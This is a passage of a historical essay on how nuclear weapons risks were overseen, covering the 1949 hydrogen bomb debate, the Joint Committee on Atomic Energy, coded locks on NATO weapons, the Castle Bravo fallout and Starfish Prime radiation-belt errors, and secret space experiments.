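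The Act's provisions on danger were much weaker than its provisions on information. Before the commission could license a peaceful use of atomic energy, it had to estimate the social, political, economic and international effects, send Congress a report through the president, and wait 90 days. Congress imposed no such duty for a new weapon. The commission also set the safety standards for its own work. Members of the joint committee could ask about a catastrophic risk and expect an answer, but the Act did not require anyone to estimate the risk beforehand.

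Britain decided to build its bomb in January 1947, the month the commission started work, and gave legislators no comparable role. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five other ministers approved the project in a secret cabinet committee called GEN 163. Attlee had left out the two economic ministers who had objected to the cost the previous autumn, and he told neither the full cabinet nor Parliament. The House of Commons first heard of the work in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned atomic weapons in a short answer about the modern weapons Britain was developing. The ministers who made the decision were all civilian politicians, so Britain had civilian control, but Parliament could not oversee the decision because it did not know about it.

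### The advisers reject the hydrogen bomb

The joint committee was fairly passive until the autumn of 1949. On 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than American officials had expected. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, sent his colleagues a memorandum urging work on the Super, Teller's fusion weapon. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) said he believed the memorandum had started the whole debate.

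The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members, including Conant and Fermi, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, while Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. They heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee came closer to outside review than anything in the Manhattan Project, because its members had other careers and did not run the weapons programme. But several of them had helped build the first bombs, and they answered to the commission, whose plans they were reviewing.

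The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. A fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, probably by first igniting tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Only an actual test could show whether a design worked. If it did, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion larger, with no limit except the difficulty of delivering the bomb. The same report recommended producing more fissionable material and developing atomic bombs for use on the battlefield, so the members were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

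Yet none of the eight endorsed a high-priority programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority statement that the Super should never be produced. They argued that its "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage, that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that the radioactivity from a few very large bombs might have global effects. They doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one. They thought that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super.

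Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a minority statement in stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their refusal was conditional, while the majority proposed to give up the weapon whatever the Soviet government did. Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to declare that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the bomb. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors.

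These men were legally responsible for giving scientific and technical advice, but much of what they wrote was about ethics and foreign policy. A critic could fairly say that they were using their authority on physics to settle a question of values, as Compton had in 1942. Unlike Compton, they could not settle it themselves, and they left the decision to people with the authority to make it, along with a written account of their reasons and their disagreement. They also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement of policy.

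### A divided commission

The commissioners normally decided for themselves whether to develop a new type of weapon, after consulting the Defense Department. They thought the consequences of the hydrogen bomb were so great that they had a duty to take the question to Truman. Their memorandum of 9 November listed the premises on which all five agreed (printed with a covering letter by Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). One was that radioactivity from perhaps ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the Earth's atmosphere. The commissioners hoped to have a tentative answer on this soon.

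So a civilian agency had told the president in writing about a possible worldwide catastrophe and admitted that it did not know the answer.

The commissioners then split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, a physicist, recommended against developing the Super at that time. Lilienthal believed that it would add little to American strength and would convince much of the world that the United States was resigned to war. Smyth favoured new negotiations, and pointed out that the government could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He also wrote to the president that he was keenly aware of his "lack of special competence" in such questions.

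Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed, they would go ahead with the bomb, provided the military agreed. Dean argued that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a monopoly and alarm allies in Western Europe. He also thought it was a mistake to give up a weapon before anyone had properly judged its military value.

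### The joint committee pushes for the bomb

The commissioners said Truman had to decide soon mainly because of pressure from Congress. A subcommittee of the joint committee had visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and come back enthusiastic about a programme at the highest priority. McMahon, now the joint committee's chairman, planned to call a special meeting of the full committee within weeks. He had also ordered his staff to study the hydrogen bomb and its bearing on international control (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950).

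McMahon then sent Truman what he called easily his longest letter to him. He began by pointing out an inconsistency in the advisers' case: they had called the Super a wholly new kind of weapon, but had also said that ordinary atomic bombs would do nearly as well in retaliation. He calculated that it would take about 143 existing bombs to match a Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. An attacker who used half a dozen Supers on the largest industrial areas could save hundreds of ordinary bombs for the airfields from which the victim might strike back.

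He also rejected the moral argument, writing that "there is no moral dividing line that I can see" between one big explosion and many smaller ones doing the same damage. By his figures, Allied raids had killed 135,000 people in Hamburg and 85,000 in one night in Tokyo, compared with 65,000 at Hiroshima. He considered a pledge without inspection worthless, especially after the United States had spent three years insisting on strict controls for atomic bombs. He thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the Super first.

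McMahon gave fallout only a few lines, listing it among the "make-weight arguments" and writing that he had been advised contamination would merely resemble the aftermath of ordinary fission bombs. That same month, the advisers were alarmed about global effects and the commission was waiting for an answer. McMahon had the best access to secret information of any legislator, and he gave the president the most confident risk estimate of the three. His estimate favoured the project McMahon wanted.

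McMahon supported the bomb because he judged that a world in which only the Soviet Union had the Super would be more dangerous than one in which both countries had it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reached the same conclusion on 23 November 1949 in *The United States Military Position*, which called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable". *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes a "military-Congressional alliance". Congress had designed the joint committee to oversee a civilian agency, and the committee's chairman sided with the generals when most of that agency's commissioners urged restraint.

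### What Truman decided

On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that he had directed the commission to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the "hydrogen or superbomb". He did not mention the possible pollution of the atmosphere. The public learned of the decision only after he had made it, and Congress as a whole never voted on it.

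His letter to Lilienthal that day (*Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*) was worded more narrowly. It told the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. But the advisers had already explained that the only way to establish feasibility was to build and detonate a bomb. According to a later Defense Department paper, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the letter also ordered work to begin at the same time on turning the device into a usable weapon and on the means to carry it.

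*NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy review that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes his advisers' warning that a programme to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible might prejudge more fundamental decisions, such as whether to stockpile it. Anyone hoping to stop the bomb at one of those later decisions would have faced a tested design, the aircraft to carry it and a military that already planned around both.

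Truman also directed officials to release no further information about the weapon without his approval, although both sides had wanted more disclosure. Most of the commissioners and all the advisers had asked for a public statement explaining what the bomb was. McMahon had urged Truman to tell the United Nations about it, arguing that the people of New York were entitled to know that a bomb on a single merchant ship might destroy their city.

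Procedurally, this was a great improvement on Trinity. An elected president decided after reading competing arguments from civilians, some of whom told him plainly to refuse. Whether he chose well is a separate question. The physicist Eugene Wigner, whom Bridger quotes, thought that someone would have invented the hydrogen bomb by 1960 even if Teller had never been born. Even if Wigner was right, the weapon might have been delayed by several years, since the United States tested its first full design in November 1952. After the government declassified the advisers' report in 1974, the former Livermore director Herbert York reviewed it in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged their opposition to have been basically correct.

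The advice later damaged Oppenheimer. In 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's staff director on the joint committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and the commission held a hearing on his security clearance the next year. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the commission's lawyer questioned him closely about the 1949 report. Oppenheimer first said his opposition had not been unqualified or permanent, then agreed he had signed a statement that the hydrogen bomb should never be produced. He lost his clearance. The hearing covered much more than the hydrogen bomb, but any adviser thinking of opposing a weapon could see that his reasons might later be used as evidence against him.

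### Locks on the weapons in Europe

The joint committee's best work on safety concerned existing bombs. Under the 1946 Act the weapons belonged to the commission, and only the president could hand them to the armed forces. Civilian custody soon weakened. By 1950 the commission had eleven employees at its storage site in Killeen, Texas, while the military had five hundred, including all the guards. By early 1959 the armed forces had custody of every thermonuclear weapon stored at their own bases.

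The United States was also supplying nuclear weapons for its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles in Europe. American law required Americans to keep custody of these weapons until war broke out. Members of the joint committee suspected that this custody was only nominal and that the allies shared possession in practice. They discussed the matter with officials in a secret session on 2 February 1960. The next morning a New York newspaper carried a well-informed story about the meeting, and President Eisenhower had to discuss the subject in public. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, recounts the episode in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*.

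Even other parts of the government had difficulty finding out what was happening at the bases. The State Department tried to send someone to look at typical sites, but he got no further than Paris because General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, objected to an inspection by the United States alone. The joint committee had a stronger legal claim to information and controlled legislation that the military needed.

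In November and December 1960, a group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Representative Chet Holifield, visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. John Graham, the commission's acting chairman, went with them, according to the committee's letter presenting the results. Consultants from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories went through the report word for word.

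The group came back worried about accidental detonation and about who actually controlled the weapons. It seriously doubted that NATO's alert procedures complied with American law. It also pointed out that an enemy with conventional weapons might overrun units near the border while they waited for permission to fire. A local commander in that position would have had a strong reason to fire without permission, and often little besides his orders to prevent him from doing so.

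The report recommended electronic devices that could keep a weapon from working until someone with authority released it. Two of the consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, had been looking into such devices. Holifield later told General Lyman Lemnitzer, in a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that the group had asked the president to use them to improve custody. Officials called them permissive links, and later permissive action links. Each was essentially a coded lock built into the weapon. A soldier who seized a bomb, or a pilot who decided to start a war on his own, would lack the code needed to use it.

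Holifield sent the report to the new president, John F. Kennedy. The *NSAM List*, an index of Kennedy's national security orders, includes a White House memorandum of 6 April 1961 on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. The Joint Chiefs opposed the locks, arguing that no single device could make a weapon both safer and readier to fire. One engineer who demonstrated a prototype recalled officers calling it an interesting solution to a problem they did not have. The military's concern about readiness was reasonable, because the batteries in early models sometimes ran down without warning, which made the bomb impossible to unlock.

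By the spring of 1962 Kennedy had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. Officials explained this to Holifield and other senior members on 1 May and assured them that the locks had top priority, according to *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). On 6 June Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces held. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority.

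About eighteen months passed between the inspection and the order. The committee had raised the issue under Eisenhower, examined the weapons itself and proposed the remedy that Kennedy adopted against the wishes of the Joint Chiefs. Kennedy and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out the options, also deserve some of the credit, and Holifield's account naturally emphasises his own committee's role.

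The inspectors were only partly outsiders. Agnew and Foster came from laboratories that designed the bombs, and Graham ran the agency that paid for them. But none of them answered to the commanders who held the weapons in Europe, and they knew enough to recognise a bad arrangement. The locks also conflicted little with the committee's loyalties. A member who wanted as many nuclear weapons as possible could support the locks wholeheartedly, because they made it easier to justify sending more weapons to Europe.

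### From overseer to promoter

Critics accuse the joint committee of promoting the technology it was supposed to oversee, and much of the evidence comes from people who admired it. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published the main study of the committee in 1961, considered it probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history. They attributed its power partly to its "positive sense of mission", meaning its commitment to developing atomic energy. From late 1949 the committee urged a willing but cautious commission to expand its programmes. It ignored budget ceilings that would have ruled out projects it liked. Another scholar's list of the committee's achievements begins with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

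Several features of the committee made this likely. Senators could join without giving up another post, so the seats probably appealed most to members who already cared about atomic energy. They could stay as long as they liked, and few left. Most of their colleagues knew little about the subject and could not see the secret files, so when the committee was united, Congress almost always followed it. Green and Rosenthal noted that Congress therefore had fewer alternatives, and that the committee and the executive branch settled many important questions privately.

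Representative Craig Hosmer, a member of the joint committee, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies the committee should decide and which the commission should. After Symington joined the committee in 1971, he was shocked by how close it was to the commission and the Pentagon. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear-powered ships and submarines cost billions of dollars.

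The charge can be overstated, because the committee did stand up to officials. In the 1950s it fought bitterly with Strauss, the commission's chairman, when he withheld information on the grounds that he was also the president's confidential adviser. Ramey also describes an attempt to suppress unclassified information that pointed to somewhat greater hazards from fallout, a danger that the commission's own tests had by then made hard to ignore. However, the committee usually challenged officials to get information or to make them build more and faster, and only occasionally to make them more careful.

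The Atomic Energy Commission's role in civilian nuclear power eventually led to its abolition. The commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety, and by the early 1970s critics regarded this as a plain conflict of interest. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which also inherited the weapons programme. Other congressional committees began to take over parts of the joint committee's jurisdiction. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and other critics said that it had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology to more countries.

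The House stripped the joint committee of its power over legislation in January 1977, and both houses voted to abolish it that August. The U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy abolished* dates the abolition to 20 September. The committee's opponents mostly wanted to slow nuclear power, deal with radioactive waste and stop the spread of weapons. The hydrogen bomb decision and the military's handling of its warheads had little to do with the committee's abolition.

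The law that abolished the joint committee passed its best-known power to ordinary congressional committees, by requiring the new secretary of energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the committees responsible for their work "fully and currently informed". Congress had already used the same words for the Senate committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 still called oversight of intelligence dysfunctional, and suggested a joint committee modelled on the atomic one, as some people now do for artificial intelligence. In reply, the Congressional Research Service asked whether the intelligence committees were making proper use of their existing right to be informed.

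## Castle Bravo and Starfish Prime: two tests whose effects were underestimated

The joint committee could learn from the Atomic Energy Commission only what the commission's own scientists knew, and those scientists and their military partners badly underestimated the effects of at least two large tests. Castle Bravo, in 1954, dropped dangerous fallout on inhabited islands and a fishing boat. Starfish Prime, in 1962, surrounded the Earth with a belt of radiation that disabled satellites. Neither test came close to ending life on Earth, but largely the same community of weapons scientists had ruled out the ignition of the atmosphere, so these mistakes affect how far anyone should trust that conclusion.

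### The lithium error

Bravo was the first shot of Operation Castle, a series of hydrogen bomb tests in the Marshall Islands, which the United States administered for the United Nations. The first full hydrogen device, Mike, had worked in 1952, but it weighed 80,000 pounds and its fuel needed constant refrigeration. Bravo instead used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium as fuel.

The fuel contained lithium to make tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the lighter form of the metal, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium. The designers expected the heavier form, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. They had removed much of it, but only 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The fast neutrons in a fusion explosion can also split lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron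 that can split more lithium. Ord recounts that the lithium-7 supplied more energy than the lithium-6.

The Castle Bravo device exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 with a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, while the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives 6.

Those figures were best guesses, and the designers had also worked out an upper limit. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history based on the test organisation's records, describes a message of 18 February 1954 that put the largest possible yield at about 15 megatons, a figure "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the site, used an even higher limit to decide how far away the aircraft should stay, which may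 have saved their crews.

### The decision to fire

Major General Percy Clarkson of the Army commanded the joint task force that carried out the Castle tests. His scientific director was Alvin Graves, a civilian physicist from Los Alamos.

Before Mike, an earlier task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Afterwards, scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of Mike's radioactive debris. Planners reasoned that the rest had risen into the stratosphere, the calm upper layer of the atmosphere, and would sink so slowly that it would be harmless by the time it landed. Budgets were also tight, and in 1953 they decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders during Castle.

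Some officers wanted to rely on the stratosphere even more. Commander Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, proposed relaxing the rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands. The task force kept the rule and made its fallout forecasts more cautious by counting debris that fell within twelve hours instead of six and by including smaller particles.

At the midnight briefing before the 6:45 a.m. detonation, the forecasters expected light, variable winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet and could not give a firm direction. They therefore assumed what they thought was the worst possible case, a 10-knot wind from the west. On that assumption, the combined winds pointed towards Rongelap and Rongerik atolls. According to the official record, the people at the briefing discussed Rongelap by name, estimated that fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to travel that far, and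 concluded that none should reach it.

Critics have long cited that wind as proof that Clarkson knowingly endangered the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the low winds had almost nothing to do with the islanders' exposure. The forecasters had assumed the fallout would come from a column of debris 15 miles wide, reaching up to the stratosphere. But the top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and it was full of pulverised coral heavy enough to fall back within hours. A danger zone drawn around a cloud that wide would have included both atolls.

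Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the lithium error did not cause the exposures, though it made them worse. A later Castle test of 7 megatons produced a cloud nearly as tall, and all the Castle tests at Bikini left measurable fallout on Rongelap. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the Defense Department, and they wrote partly to rebut critics who had testified to Congress, so they had reasons to defend the task force. But their case for a wide cloud is strong, because scientists who mapped fallout at sea from another Castle test found a similarly broad pattern.

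Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, came close to foreseeing the problem. He reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the cloud's stratospheric top. Before Bravo, the task force treated this as an academic question.

### The islanders and the fishermen

Within five hours of the explosion, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. By nine that evening, headquarters had enough information to conclude that it would have to evacuate Rongerik and, by inference, Rongelap. Mistakes in the command ship's radio room delayed the orders for survey flights by about twelve hours. A radiation monitor who reached Rongerik the next morning began evacuating its 28 American servicemen on his own initiative.

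A destroyer arrived to evacuate the people of Rongelap on the morning of 3 March, two days after the explosion. By then Jabwe, the atoll's health practitioner, had guessed what the powder was, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water. The task force had not advised the islanders on what to do about fallout.

The 64 people on Rongelap Island each received an estimated 130 roentgens, more than thirty times the task force's limit of 3.9 for its own members. Over the following weeks, their blood counts fell, many developed skin burns, and some lost hair. Most recovered from these early effects, but the exposure did lasting harm, especially to the children. Doctors advised against any further exposure for at least twelve years, but the authorities returned them after three years to the island, where radiation was about eight times the normal background level.

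Ships also evacuated 18 people who were fishing at a neighbouring atoll and 154 from Utirik, farther east. The command did not evacuate the 401 people listed as living on Ailuk because it judged that none of them would fall ill. Two ships were available, and the islanders' expected lifetime dose was several times the task force's limit. Kunkle and Ristvet, who usually defend the task force, concede that leaving them there was arguably wrong. They estimate that about 665 people were overexposed, a figure that apparently includes the servicemen and everyone on Ailuk.

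The task force did not know about the Japanese tuna boat *Daigo Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon No. 5*) until newspapers reported on 16 March that it had come home contaminated. It had been fishing about 25 miles outside the published Danger Area, with 23 men aboard. The Danger Area was meant mainly to keep foreign observers from learning the bombs' yields, so being outside it did not mean a boat was safe from fallout. For safety, the task force searched a separate sector that extended 500 miles downwind, but its radar did not detect the boat.

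The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors blamed infection and excessive transfusions rather than radiation, and two-thirds of the crew did catch hepatitis. Even if they were right, he was in hospital because fallout had landed on his boat.

### What the commission disclosed

Within a week of the explosion, the task force had worked out that much of the fallout had come from the top of the cloud. On 31 March AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told the press that the wind "failed to follow the predictions" and had shifted south, carrying the fallout over the islands. Strauss may have believed this, since the commission's advisers heard the same day that the fallout had covered only a narrow strip. On 9 April the task force told AEC headquarters that the forecast and actual winds had differed very little, but the shifting wind still became the popular explanation.

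Strauss also suggested to the president's press secretary that the *Lucky Dragon* was probably a "Red spy ship". Blaming a chance change in the weather or a spying fisherman would have put the fault outside the commission. The better explanation was that the commission's experts had misunderstood how a large bomb spreads its debris, but admitting this would have raised doubts about every later test.

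### Who could have stopped Bravo

The people who knew most about the fallout risk before the test, and who estimated it, belonged to the task force or to laboratories that worked for it. Clarkson accepted the risk when he let the countdown continue. He, the commission or the president could have postponed the shot. The leaders of Rongelap had heard in February that tests were coming to Bikini, but nobody appears to have asked for their consent.

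Civilian control did not fill this gap. The hydrogen bomb programme belonged to the AEC, a civilian agency that by law set its own safety standards, and the scientific director at the site was also a civilian. The agency's officials and the director wanted the test to succeed as much as the general did. Their civilian authority did not make them independent of the project or give them reason to doubt that the cloud would be narrow.

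Before Bravo, Pate had suggested that very large explosions might disturb the weather and perhaps even start a typhoon. Graves and others rejected this, and Clarkson withdrew Pate's report in December 1953. Graves thought withdrawing it was too drastic and asked the US Weather Bureau to review it. When Congress's joint committee asked about weather effects, the task force replied on 12 February 1954 that it planned to study them during the tests. The study found nothing significant. The project therefore faced questions from legislators and some outside review before Bravo, but these concerned the weather, and the fallout forecast went largely unchallenged.

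### How a bomb makes a radiation belt

Starfish Prime was much more public. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Scientists and military officers wanted to know what a nuclear explosion would do in space, especially in the Earth's magnetic field.

When a uranium nucleus splits, its two fragments are unstable and throw off fast electrons, about six in all. On the ground, the surrounding air soon stops them. In space they can travel freely until the magnetic field catches them. The NASA physicist Wilmot Hess, in *The Man-Made Radiation Belts*, breaks their motion into three parts:

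- **Circling.** The magnetic force bends an electron's path into a small circle around a field line, which it completes in about a millionth of a second.
- **Bouncing.** The electron also slides along the line towards one of the poles. The lines crowd together there, and the strengthening field pushes it back. It travels between its northern and southern turning points about once a second.
- **Drifting.** The field is slightly weaker on the side of each circle farther from the Earth, so the circles do not quite close. The electron creeps eastward and goes around the planet in about an hour.

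A burst of electrons from one place therefore spreads into a shell around the whole Earth within hours. Electrons whose turning points are low enough hit the atmosphere and are lost from the shell. Those with higher turning points meet very little air to stop them.

The radiation belt that Starfish Prime created should not have surprised anyone. Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at Livermore, had predicted the effect, and in 1958 the United States confirmed it with Argus, a series of three much smaller explosions that produced thin, weak belts. But nobody had established how strong a belt a bomb of more than a megaton would make, or how long it would last.

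### The predictions and the protests

The public argument was mostly about whether the explosion would damage the Earth's natural belts of trapped radiation, which James Van Allen of the University of Iowa had discovered in 1958. Some European scientists warned that it would shake many particles out of the belts and seriously damage them. Most American physicists who worked on the subject disagreed. At a press conference in May 1962, President Kennedy answered the critics: "Van Allen says it is not going to affect the belt."

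Gutierrez (2021) is only partly fair in writing, in *Why the U.S. once set off a nuclear bomb in space*, that Van Allen was wrong. Van Allen's mistake concerned the new radiation. According to Time, he and other American scientists had predicted that any radiation the bomb added would disappear within a few days. As for the natural belt, Hess reports that later measurements showed no large change in its high-energy protons, and that in theory Starfish could hardly have removed more than a few per cent of its particles.

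People also objected for moral and political reasons. Smithsonian magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific* (2012) describes protests from Tokyo to London, where 300 people demonstrated outside the American embassy and a canon of St Paul's Cathedral called the test "an evil thing". The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* called the test a crime, although the Soviets had exploded the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba less than nine months earlier. In October 1962 the Soviet Union began its own high-altitude tests, which created more radiation belts.

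### The damage in orbit

Starfish raised the number of electrons in the inner part of the natural belt by several orders of magnitude. On magnetic field lines that cross the equator about 2.5 Earth radii from the planet's centre, the electrons lasted only a few days on average, much as the scientists had predicted. Closer in, at about 1.3 radii, they lasted about a year on average. Many satellites flew through this inner region, and traces of the added electrons remained for at least a decade.

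Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the AEC, wrote that "this result contravened all our predictions." The explosion's electromagnetic pulse was also much larger than expected and put out streetlights in Hawaii, nearly 1,000 miles away.

The electrons slowly ruined the solar cells that powered satellites. Ariel, Britain's first satellite, stopped transmitting after about a week, and the American satellites TRAAC and Transit 4B failed after about a month. *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015) gives the best-supported total, seven satellites lost within months. About two dozen were working at the time, according to The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime*. DatacenterDynamics' *Wargames in space threaten satellite security and sustainability* names nine damaged or lost, but its list includes Explorer 15, which NASA launched more than three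 months after the explosion.

Even seven is not an exact count of the satellites that Starfish alone destroyed. Stassinopoulos names the communications satellite Telstar as the first to fail, but Hess, writing in 1963, says it survived for a long time. The Soviet tests also damaged Telstar.

Hess calculated that an astronaut orbiting at about 1,000 miles, in the most intense part of the belt, would receive 24 roentgens an hour even behind heavy shielding. A dose of about 500 roentgens would be fatal. He thought that larger explosions could make a belt more than a thousand times as intense, which would close large regions of space to astronauts for long periods.

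Many more people knew about the risk from Starfish than about the risk from Bravo. President Kennedy knew that scientists disagreed, and the public had heard about the dispute weeks before the launch. Kennedy could have cancelled the test, but he accepted the risk. Foreign governments could only protest, although one of the lost satellites was British.

Van Allen worked at a university, so he was also closer to an outside reviewer than anyone who had assessed Bravo's fallout. But he had helped with the Argus explosions, and the field was only four years old. An outside expert may know no more than the insiders when hardly anyone has data. Kennedy adopted a rule on dangerous experiments the following year.

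### Can the ignition calculation survive these errors?

Ord points out that Los Alamos spent much longer calculating Bravo's yield than it had spent on the wartime ignition calculation, and by 1954 it knew more about fusion, but it still made a major error. He argues that if human survival depends on a calculation, the chance of such an error should be below 1 per cent.

The chance of such an error limits how much safety a proof of impossibility can offer:

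**remaining risk = chance that the proof is wrong × chance of disaster if it is wrong**

If one proof in a hundred contained a serious mistake, and a mistaken proof left a one-in-a-thousand chance that the air would ignite, the risk would be ten in a million, more than three times the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton. Nobody knows the right numbers, but Bravo makes it harder to insist that the chance of a serious mistake in the proof was negligible.

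The strongest reply is that predicting a yield and proving an impossibility are different tasks. A physicist predicting a yield has to get every important reaction about right, since leaving one out can change the answer by a factor of three, but a proof of impossibility needs only an upper limit, so he can assume the worst wherever he is unsure. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did this with nitrogen in 1946. The Bravo designers did not assume the worst about lithium-7 when they predicted the yield. Their separate estimate of the largest possible yield, about 15 megatons, was just high enough. On yield, then, Bravo is much stronger evidence against the physicists' best guess than against their upper limit.

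The failure of Castle Bravo's fallout forecast is harder to explain, because the forecasters had also made cautious assumptions, allowing for more hours, smaller particles and a wider spread. The forecast still fell short because their picture of the cloud was wrong. An impossibility proof can fail in the same way if it omits a mechanism, and the 1946 report acknowledged that it could not exclude every other way for the air to burn. The enormous gap between Trinity's energy and the energy needed to ignite the air protected against wrong numbers in the calculation, but less reliably against a process that nobody had included.

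Two famous failures also give a misleading impression of how often these experts were wrong. Before the Mike test, its leaders met oceanographers from the Scripps Institution and engineers from Harvard to consider whether the explosion could trigger an underwater landslide and a destructive tsunami. The group judged this too unlikely to justify major changes to the test. Two other researchers found no appreciable chance that dust from such bombs would cool the planet. No tsunami or cooling followed. These outcomes are weaker evidence of the experts' accuracy than they might seem, because a test with a one-in-twenty chance of causing a tsunami would usually not cause one. The Scripps scientists had written that a destructive wave "can by no means be ruled out".

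A red team might not have found the lithium error, since that required specialised knowledge of nuclear physics. The fallout forecast would have been easier to challenge. Nobody had found 95 per cent of the debris from the Mike test, though Plank had already suggested where some of it might have gone. Reviewers could have started by asking why the missing debris was considered reassuring.

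## Kennedy's 1963 rule on dangerous experiments and its successors

President Kennedy learned before the Starfish Prime test that scientists disagreed about its effects, largely because they were arguing in public. On 17 April 1963, nine months after the test, he signed a rule that required agencies to bring such questions to the White House in advance, whether or not the public had heard about them. Two earlier space projects had raised the same problem. The government kept the Argus nuclear tests secret until months after they ended. It let outside scientists examine a plan to put a belt of copper needles into orbit, but slowly and incompletely.

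### The secret explosions of 1958

Argus tested Nicholas Christofilos's prediction that a nuclear explosion in space would create a radiation belt. According to the Defense Department's official history, *Operation Argus 1958* (Jones, Doyle and colleagues, 1982), the military was interested because a strong enough belt might disrupt radio and radar, damage the fuses of missile warheads that flew through it, and endanger spacecraft crews. In February 1958 the chairman of the President's Science Advisory Committee convened a group of scientists at Livermore, who recommended a test as soon as possible. President Eisenhower approved the idea on 6 March and the operation on 1 May. In late August and early September, a Navy force of nine ships and about 4,500 men launched three small warheads from the South Atlantic to a height of about 300 miles.

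This was the only clandestine series in 17 years of American atmospheric testing. The electrons would spread around the world, so any country with suitable instruments could study them if it knew when to look. Planners invented cover stories, and most of the participating military personnel did not know the real purpose. The planners also hurried because a moratorium on atmospheric tests seemed likely that autumn, taking five months instead of the usual year or more.

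The government did not acknowledge Argus until March 1959. *Setting Fire to the Last Forest* (Barentine, 2025) reports that scientists then protested that many of them had known nothing about the extra electrons in the upper atmosphere. The belts these electrons formed had turned out to be weak and short-lived, but nobody outside the project had been able to ask what would happen if they weren't. Eisenhower had scientific advice, but Jones and colleagues note that the meetings behind it included the researchers who would naturally take part in any test.

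### Needles in orbit

Project West Ford also began in secret in 1958. Long-distance military radio relied on signals reflecting off the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that nuclear explosions could disrupt. Engineers at the Lincoln Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped devise a replacement, a belt of several hundred million copper needles, each less than two centimetres long, about 3,600 kilometres up. The belt would be almost impossible for an enemy to jam or destroy. The Air Force agreed to pay for a test.

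Astronomers feared that the needles would scatter sunlight into their telescopes and interfere with radio astronomy. The risk was far from catastrophic, but it raised the same question of who may alter an environment that everyone shares. After the recent criticism of Argus, the laboratory asked for scientists' views early. The Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, set up a committee under the engineer Oswald Villard. In April 1960 it recommended, in a confidential report, that the Air Force end the project.

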